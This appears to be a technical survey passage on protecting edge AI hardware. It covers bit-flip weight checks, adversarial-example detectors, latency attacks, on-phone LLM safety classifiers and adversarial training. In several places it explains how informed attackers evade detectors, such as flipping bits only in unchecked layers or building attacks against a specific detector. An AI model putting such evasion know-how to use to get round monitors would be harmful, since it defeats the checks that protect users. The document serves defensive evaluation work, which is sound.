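The simplest defence is to check whether the weights have changed. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divide the weights into groups and store a two-bit signature for each group on the chip, out of the attacker's reach. If the 8-bit weights in a group add up to $M$, the two bits are

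$$S_A=\lfloor M/256\rfloor\bmod 2\qquad S_B=\lfloor M/128\rfloor\bmod 2$$

The attack nearly always flips a weight's leading bit, which changes $M$ by 128 and therefore changes $S_B$. For example, the weights 5, −20, 12 and 30 add up to 27, so both bits are 0. Flipping the leading bit of 5 turns it into −123, and the sum becomes −101. $S_B$ changes to 1, which reveals the attack.

If the attacker also flips the leading bit of −20, that weight becomes 108, the sum returns to 27, and the signature looks correct. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses the second weight, the original sum is 67 and the sum after both flips is −189, so $S_A$ changes. RADAR also forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory, in a pattern the attacker doesn't know.

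On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of every 10 flipped bits. It then sets every weight in a damaged group to zero, which works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero. After ten flips, accuracy recovered from 0.18% to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.3% with groups of 128. For groups of 512, the signatures take up 5.6 KB, and checking them added 1.8% to inference time in simulation.

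Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, instead calculate one 8-bit hash for each layer they check. The hash starts at zero and takes in the weights one at a time:

$$h_i=T\left[h_{i-1}\oplus x_i\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the next weight, $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, and $T$ is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. No two entries are the same, so changing one weight always changes the final hash. If the attacker changes several weights, the changes cancel out with probability 1/256.

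HASHTAG checks only the layers where changing the sign of a weight would affect the loss most. Checking one to five layers, it detected all 50 attacks on each of six models. By the same rule as for AdvScan's false alarms, the true miss rate on each model could still be as high as about 6%. HASHTAG's lack of false alarms is more certain than AdvScan's because undamaged weights always give the same hash.

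On a Jetson TX2 board, computing the hashes took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of GPU inference time. Javaheripi and Koushanfar also report that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but this comparison is misleading. It measures each check as a share of inference time, and HASHTAG's share is based on a CPU that takes 20.9 seconds to run ResNet-18. HASHTAG's check takes about 1% of inference time on the board's GPU, while RADAR's share is 1.8%.

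HASHTAG's weakness is that it checks only some layers, whereas RADAR checks all of them. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG checks, but they tested it with the standard attack, which doesn't use that knowledge. An attacker who did use it would flip bits only in the unchecked layers. This would probably take more flips, but HASHTAG would not detect any of them.

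The more recent *SANAI* (2026) also reduces storage. It stores 14 check bits in the lowest bits of each block of 16 weights, where they hardly affect the model, so the check needs no extra memory for signatures.

### What BARE-AI counts

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, look for the effects of flipped bits instead of checking the weights. They add counters to an accelerator that collect statistics on each layer's activations, including:

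- the average and the variance
- sparsity, the share of activations that are zero or nearly zero
- entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread
- kurtosis, which rises when a few values are extreme
- the difference in direction from a stored profile of normal activations

Suppose a layer normally produces the activations 0, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 0.75 and their sparsity is 62.5%. A flipped bit makes one weight very large, and two of the zeros become 41 and 37. The average rises to 10.5 and the sparsity falls to 37.5%.

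A classifier trained on statistics from clean and damaged models checks whether the pattern is normal. If it isn't, BARE-AI finds the layers whose statistics have changed most and replaces the most extreme weights in each layer with that layer's average.

The attacker in this scenario knows the model and BARE-AI's design, and can flip bits in DRAM. The counters and the classifier need only a few kilobytes, so they fit in on-chip memory, which this kind of attack can't reach. Rahaman and colleagues point out that protecting so little memory with error-correcting codes also adds little overhead, while protecting all the weights would add a lot.

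### How well BARE-AI detects flipped bits

Detection depends heavily on which part of a weight the attacker changes. A 32-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 mantissa bits that hold its digits.

| Bits flipped | Detection accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
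| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The missed mantissa flips matter little, because they barely change the weight and usually do little harm. The false positive rates are harder to explain, because false positives occur on undamaged models and their frequency shouldn't depend on which bits an attacker would have flipped. Rahaman and colleagues may have trained or tuned a separate detector for each row, which a device couldn't do without knowing the attack in advance.

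Other results are also inconsistent. BARE-AI detected single random flips with 91.3% accuracy, but the table implies about 79% if those flips were spread evenly over all 32 bits, because most would fall in the mantissa. Accuracy rose to 97.4% for eight random flips but was only about 93% for 1,000, although more damage should be easier to detect.

Detection accuracy was still at least 93.8% for attacks designed to keep the statistics close to normal. It was above 95% on 8-bit image classifiers but lower on most language models, ranging from 74% to 95%.

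Two features of the design could reduce accuracy in service. Rahaman and colleagues rank the model's loss among the most useful statistics, but calculating a classification loss requires the correct answer, which a working device doesn't have. Activations also change with the input, so fog or darkness could look like damage to the weights. Rahaman and colleagues leave tests of such harmless changes to future work. A false alarm could do lasting harm, because the repair step might overwrite healthy weights.

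Repair works much less well than detection in some tests. After an attack flipped 100 sign bits, repair raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.3% to only 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. But on ImageNet, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. Reloading a clean copy of the weights would be safer if the device has one.

### The price of more counters

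Each counter takes time, so the designer has to decide how many to use. With about 20 counters, accuracy was 93.6% and inference took 6.3% longer. More counters added little accuracy, while the extra time kept rising in proportion to their number. The full set has these costs:

| Model | Extra time | Extra energy | Extra chip area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.7% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 9.9% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
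| ResNet-50 | 11.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| VGG-16 | 9.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

These are estimates, since nobody has built the chip. Rahaman and colleagues designed the monitoring circuits for a 28-nanometre process and compared them with Eyeriss, an older 65-nanometre accelerator. They scaled Eyeriss's published figures to the newer process and to larger networks. The energy column also seems to cover only the monitoring circuits. If inference takes 10% longer, the rest of the accelerator stays on longer, which would add to the total energy.

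The accuracy and overhead figures also describe different classifiers. The accuracy results come from three large classifiers working together on a workstation GPU, with software in place of the counters. The overhead estimates are for a network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, which is meant to imitate the large classifiers on the chip. This small network may be less accurate, and Rahaman and colleagues don't report its accuracy separately.

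They argue that BARE-AI has an advantage over error-correcting codes because its cost stays the same however many bits the attacker flips. This is also true of RADAR and HASHTAG, which their comparison with earlier defences leaves out. The figures for ResNet-18 favour the older methods:

| | RADAR | HASHTAG | BARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Weights in every layer | Weights in 2 layers | Activations in every layer |
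| Detection | 9.6 of 10 flipped bits | 50 of 50 attacks | About 98% accuracy |
| False alarms | None, by design | None, by design | About 3–4% |
| Extra time | 1.8%, simulated | 0.4%, measured against GPU inference | 9.9%, estimated |

The tests used different attacks and hardware, but the difference in time is large, and a check that never raises a false alarm on undamaged weights is easier to use in practice. BARE-AI might still catch faults that a weight check can't, such as a faulty multiplier or a bit that flips after the chip has checked the weight. Rahaman and colleagues did not test faulty multipliers or compare BARE-AI with a weight check on these late bit flips, so it is unclear whether the extra 10% of inference time provides any protection that RADAR lacks.

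## False alarms, informed attackers and missed deadlines

A detector that checks 30 camera frames a second with a false alarm rate of 1% raises 18 false alarms a minute, or more than 1,000 an hour. BARE-AI's rate is higher, at 3% or 4%. If attacks are rare, nearly every alarm is false, however good the detector is at catching attacks.

### How many alarms are real

If a share $\pi$ of the inputs is hostile, and the detector has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

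$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is hostile, and the detector catches 99% of hostile frames with a false positive rate of 1%. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 100,000 frames in about 56 minutes. In that time, the detector will probably catch the one hostile frame, but it will also flag about 1,000 normal ones, so only about 0.1% of its alarms will be real.

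| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the last column. For half the alarms to be real, the detector must flag no more than about one normal frame in 100,000. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a test would need to run about 300,000 independent normal images without a false alarm. AdvScan's tests used about 6,400 normal images.

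*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* concludes that if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes on attacked inputs aren't very harmful, any loss of accuracy on normal inputs may be unacceptable. Some devices are therefore probably better off without a detector.

### What the device does next

An alarm doesn't determine what the device should do next. Yuhas and Easwaran point out that a vehicle has to act even when its monitor correctly rejects an image, even if it only continues as before while another model checks the image.

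Rejecting the input works well when the device can tolerate a delay. For example, a door lock that rejects a face can require a code instead. A car at 20 metres per second travels 67 centimetres between frames, so it can skip one frame but not many. Rejection also helps an attacker who only wants to disable the device, since triggering the alarm is enough.

The device could instead fall back on a slower, more reliable model. If that model takes ten times as long and runs on 1% of frames, the average time per frame rises by only 10%, but a flagged frame takes 11 times as long as usual. The fallback also has to cope with the input that caused the alarm. If that was a sticker, a radar that can't detect it is a better fallback than a second camera model trained on the same pictures.

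Handing over to a person is realistic only if alarms are rare. At 18 alarms a minute and ten seconds per check, a single camera would keep three people busy. They would probably soon start dismissing alarms without checking them.

Requiring several flagged frames in a row seems to solve the problem. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of frames, three in a row happen about once every nine hours. A detector that catches 99% of hostile frames still flags all of three consecutive hostile frames 97% of the time. Waiting for the third flag adds a delay of two frames, during which the car travels 1.3 metres.

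False alarms aren't independent, though, because fog or a dirty lens affects one frame after another. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of normal frames, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Runs of at least three then occur 2.3 times a minute. The rule cuts alarms by a factor of about eight, which is useful but far less than if false alarms were independent.

Hostile frames come in runs too. An altered road sign that stays in view for a second gives the detector 30 chances to catch it, but consecutive frames look almost the same, so if the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The rule also can't catch an attack that needs only one frame. It is most useful against scattered false alarms, such as those from sensor noise. Designers should measure it on continuous video, not on shuffled test images.

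### The record against informed attackers

These calculations all assume that the detector catches 99% of attacks. Few detectors come close to that rate once the attacker knows how they work. Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them.

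*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned such failures into evaluation standards in 2019:

- Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and build attacks specifically against it.
- Report accuracy on normal inputs. A defence that rejects inputs should come with the full curve of true against false positives.
- Check that stronger attacks succeed more often, and that a large enough change always succeeds. If not, the attack is probably faulty.
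- Release the code and the trained model so that others can test them.

The standards allow a defence to keep a secret only if the owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it. A detector's weights don't meet these conditions if every camera has the same ones, but RADAR's secret key could if each device had its own.

Adoption was slow. Five years later, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a published defence whose designers had not tested it against any adaptive attack. In their own results, an attack with 100 steps did worse than an attack with one, which was a warning sign. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

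Theory also gives reason to doubt very good results. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can serve as a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. A detector is robust in this sense if it labels the original image correctly and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$.

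Suppose an attacker alters an image by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is correct. If the detector flags it, a search of all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image will find one that the detector accepts, because the original image is that close. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

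The search is far too slow to use, but the theorem is a good check on published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied a classifier that would be right on at least 75% of attacked images, while the best known classifier managed 30% for changes of that size. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best available, mostly because their designers hadn't tested the detectors against adaptive attacks. These detectors' claims could still be true, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one, but the evidence suggests that robustness depends more on training data than on computing time.

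The check requires the true and false positive rates at the same threshold, so it doesn't work for a paper that gives only an AUC. The theorem also doesn't apply to stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't behave like a distance.

### What recent tests find

Newer papers test defences against informed attackers more often. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector for adversarial stickers and tests it against an attack built against it specifically. The detector still caught more attacks than rival detectors, which the attack wasn't designed to evade.

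Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report less encouraging figures. Their defence, like DeepFense, runs a retrained copy of the protected model alongside it. They train this copy, the verifier, on attacks aimed at both networks. The device rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the protected model chose. They compared the verifier with four common detectors, two based on the model's output scores and two on its activations, and attacked each detector directly. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each missed.

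| Dataset | Best of the four common detectors | Verifier | Verifier, different kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 97% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | almost 100% | 51% | 38% |

The verifier is clearly better, but it still misses more than half the attacks in the third column while flagging just over 5% of normal images. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it catches only 22% to 29%. In the last column, the attacker is limited in the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The verifier didn't train on these attacks, and it misses nearly all of them on two of the three datasets.

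An AUC can be misleading. For the second kind of change on CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUC is 0.65, which is better than guessing. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier catches only 3% of attacks, while flagging 5% of images at random would catch about 5%.

Most of the improvement comes from training against attacks on the verifier itself. Without this training, the verifier missed 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 in one comparison. *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, also used attacks aimed at the detector in all its final tests. The AdvScan paper tested only an attacker who shrank the change to the input until the alarm stopped.

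None of these tests covers the hardware systems described here, but one of the four common detectors measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for its class, much as DeepFense does. Until someone shows otherwise, designers should treat a detection rate against uninformed attackers as an upper limit on the rate against informed ones. This applies less to out-of-distribution monitors, which mainly deal with natural conditions such as weather rather than attacks.

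### Late results on shared hardware

Average latency is a poor guide to how often a detector misses its deadline. Suppose a detector usually takes 20 milliseconds but needs 50 on 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, with a deadline of 33 milliseconds, it is late 18 times a minute.

The worst case is also hard to establish by measurement. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) looked for the highest rate at which a network never finishes late. They ran it 1,000 times, used the five slowest runs to choose a starting rate, and adjusted the rate until no run finished late in three more batches of 1,000. But 3,000 runs without a late result are still consistent with 0.1% of results being late, which would be 108 an hour at 30 frames a second.

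They then ran two networks at once on a Jetson Orin Nano. In one setup, results arrived late even though each network had exclusive use of half the GPU's processors, which should have kept the timing steady. Together the networks drew about 20 watts, the most the board supports, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly fell to about half its maximum.

The same division worked almost perfectly on the larger Orin AGX, which can draw 50 watts. So a detector with its own processors can still slow down the protected model, because the two share a power budget.

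They also share memory. *PairSight* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the time a GPU operation takes beside another program:

$$T\approx T_{compute}+N_{miss}\,(L_{base}+Q_{shared})$$

$N_{miss}$ is the number of times the operation has to access the shared cache or DRAM, $L_{base}$ is the normal delay for each access, and $Q_{shared}$ is the extra delay while the other program's requests are in the queue.

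*Ripple* (2026) measured an average CPU memory access at 126 nanoseconds when the GPU was idle and 284 when it was busy. The chip was an NVIDIA GB10, which is much larger than anything in a camera, but the figures can illustrate how a busy GPU slows a detector. Suppose two detectors each take 4 milliseconds when the GPU is idle. The first waits for memory 2,000 times, while the second does less arithmetic but waits 20,000 times. When the GPU is busy, the first would take about 4.3 milliseconds and the second about 7.2.

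In the same measurements, the processor could read about 150 gigabytes a second while the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own cache, but about 85 gigabytes a second once the GPU also needed DRAM. This competition for DRAM favours detectors with few weights of their own, such as RobustEdge's, over those that read large dictionaries or a second copy of the network from DRAM.

The usual utilisation figure is the share of time that the GPU is running anything at all, so it doesn't measure how much capacity is left. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) found that it could reach 100% while the arithmetic units were often only 15% to 30% busy. The delay frequently came from the CPU, which schedules the GPU's work. Yuhas and Easwaran's search for a braking system capped a figure of this kind, so it may have ruled out some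 workable layouts and allowed some that overload another part of the chip.

### Inputs that take longer to process

Some software, including many object detectors, takes longer on some inputs. These detectors propose many boxes and then remove duplicates, and beyond a certain point the time needed to remove them grows with the square of the number of boxes. A crowded street can produce enough boxes to slow a detector down, and an attacker can deliberately cause the same delay.

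Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, fit their defence to the chip. They measure how quickly the chip compares boxes ($S$) and transfers data ($B$), and require the time for $C$ boxes to fit into what is left of the deadline $T$ after the network has run:

$$\frac{\alpha C^2}{S}+\frac{\beta C}{B}<T-T_{network}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Solving for $C$ gives the largest number of boxes the device can afford:

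$$C<\frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2}+\frac{4\alpha\,(T-T_{network})}{S}}-\frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

The paper's version omits the last term and has a minus sign inside the root, so it would allow fewer boxes when there is more time. A designer should use the version above instead. The object detector then trains on attacked images until its box count stays below the limit.

On a Jetson Orin NX, an attack had reduced the detector's speed to 13 frames a second, and the retrained detector ran at 43. Retraining lowered accuracy on normal images by 4.4 points for a collection of everyday photographs, the result the paper emphasises, but the same network fell from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving scenes. That large loss would affect a car even if nobody ever attacked it.

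Newer object detectors don't need to remove duplicate detections, so their running time is nearly constant. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks can instead slow the tracker, the next program, which follows each object from frame to frame. On a Jetson AGX Orin, with a common tracker and the usual limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. With the same tracker and a limit four times as large, the system using one of the detectors took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines. With two other trackers, it missed all of them.

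The attacker in these tests knows the model and can alter the digital image directly, which is harder to do than putting up a printed pattern. Capping the number of objects passed to the tracker largely restored the speed but also discarded real objects.

Detectors that can stop early, such as DNNShield and RobustEdge, take longest on the inputs that are hardest to judge, but both limit the number of steps.

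### Safety classifiers on phones

Language models on phones have much the same problem, because a safety classifier needs memory and time that the main model also needs. The classifier reads a prompt or a planned action and blocks it if it looks harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 was an early attempt, in 2024, to make one small enough for a phone. It has about a billion weights of 4 bits each, or roughly half a gigabyte.

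*LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a filter that checks prompts on the phone before they reach a small language model. In tests, the filter ran faster on a OnePlus 12 for some sets of prompts and on a Samsung S21 for others.

*MobileGrail* (2026) gives more detailed measurements for a harder task. It checks an agent that operates a phone's apps, using screenshots as well as text. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a top-end phone chip, it had these medians:

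| Version | Time per check | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |
| LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 5.64 s | 1.10 GiB |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 5.11 s | none on the phone |

On the phone, the smaller model uses much less memory than the larger one but isn't faster. The larger one takes up nearly half the memory of an 8 GB phone, not counting what the agent uses. If the agent waits for a check before each of 20 actions, the checks add more than a minute and a half in total.

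When the designers trained the guard to write shorter explanations, its average time fell by 19.4%, but its false positive rate rose to 14.3%. Passive operation would hide the delay for harmless actions such as scrolling, but the agent would still have to wait before making a payment or deleting a message.

### Spending the budget on a hardened model

A designer can avoid alarms by making the protected model harder to fool. The standard method is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, as in the 2-in-1 Accelerator. Among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training had held up over time when Tramèr wrote. But it tends to require larger networks, which is a drawback on a small chip.

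*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shrinks such networks for FPGAs. The networks identify vehicles and ships in radar images. After adversarial training, a program removes channels (groups of weights that each produce one output map) one at a time. It divides the predicted saving in time or hardware from removing each channel by a measure of that channel's importance, then removes the channel with the highest result.

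Unlike DeepFense's layout program, this one measures robustness after every removal by attacking the network again. It stops when robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value. It saves several versions along the way. Each then gets a little more adversarial training and has its weights converted to 8 bits, and the designer chooses one.

| Network and dataset | Size | Accuracy, normal images | Robust accuracy |
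|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, vehicles | 228 → 12.5 MB | 92.3 → 92.4% | 75.4 → 73.1% |
| Attn-CNN, vehicles | 1.96 → 0.54 MB | 97.6 → 97.5% | 75.7 → 73.8% |
| Two-Stream, vehicles | 1.01 → 0.18 MB | 94.8 → 94.1% | 83.8 → 82.5% |
| AlexNet, ships | 228 → 17.9 MB | 45.0 → 44.6% | 39.0 → 39.0% |

The headline reduction of 18.3 times is for AlexNet on vehicles. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 accounts for a factor of four, and AlexNet was far too large for the task. Even uncompressed, Attn-CNN is more accurate than the compressed AlexNet and about a sixth of its size. The reductions of 3.6 and 5.6 times for the two smaller networks are a better guide for someone starting from a sensible design.

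The compressed AlexNet also ran on a smaller FPGA board, the ZCU104. Its time per image fell from 2.55 to 0.82 milliseconds, and its share of the block RAM fell from 85% to 65%.

The robustness figures may be too high. Training and testing both used PGD, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that this can make a defence look stronger than it is. Each row starts from an already hardened network, so the table doesn't show how much the hardening itself reduced accuracy.

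Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that adversarial training can substantially reduce accuracy on normal images. In tests of the 2-in-1 Accelerator, an adversarially trained 18-layer network correctly classified about 82% of normal images and, at fixed precision, 47% of images attacked with AutoAttack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's ordinary 18-layer network correctly classified 93% of normal images. Their verifier flagged 5.6% of normal images and caught 43% of successful attacks.

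The two approaches seem to give similar protection against the attacks they were trained for, though the comparison is rough because the training and attacks differed. The hardened model needs one pass instead of two, always takes the same time and never raises an alarm. But it makes more mistakes on normal images, and nothing warns the device when it is wrong.

For hostile inputs on hardware with limited resources, I would start with the hardened model, because a second full network uses more resources than anything else a designer can add. Hardening doesn't protect against flipped bits and isn't designed for hidden Trojans or unfamiliar weather. The space that pruning frees is therefore better used for a checksum for the weights or a small out-of-distribution monitor than for another detector for adversarial examples.
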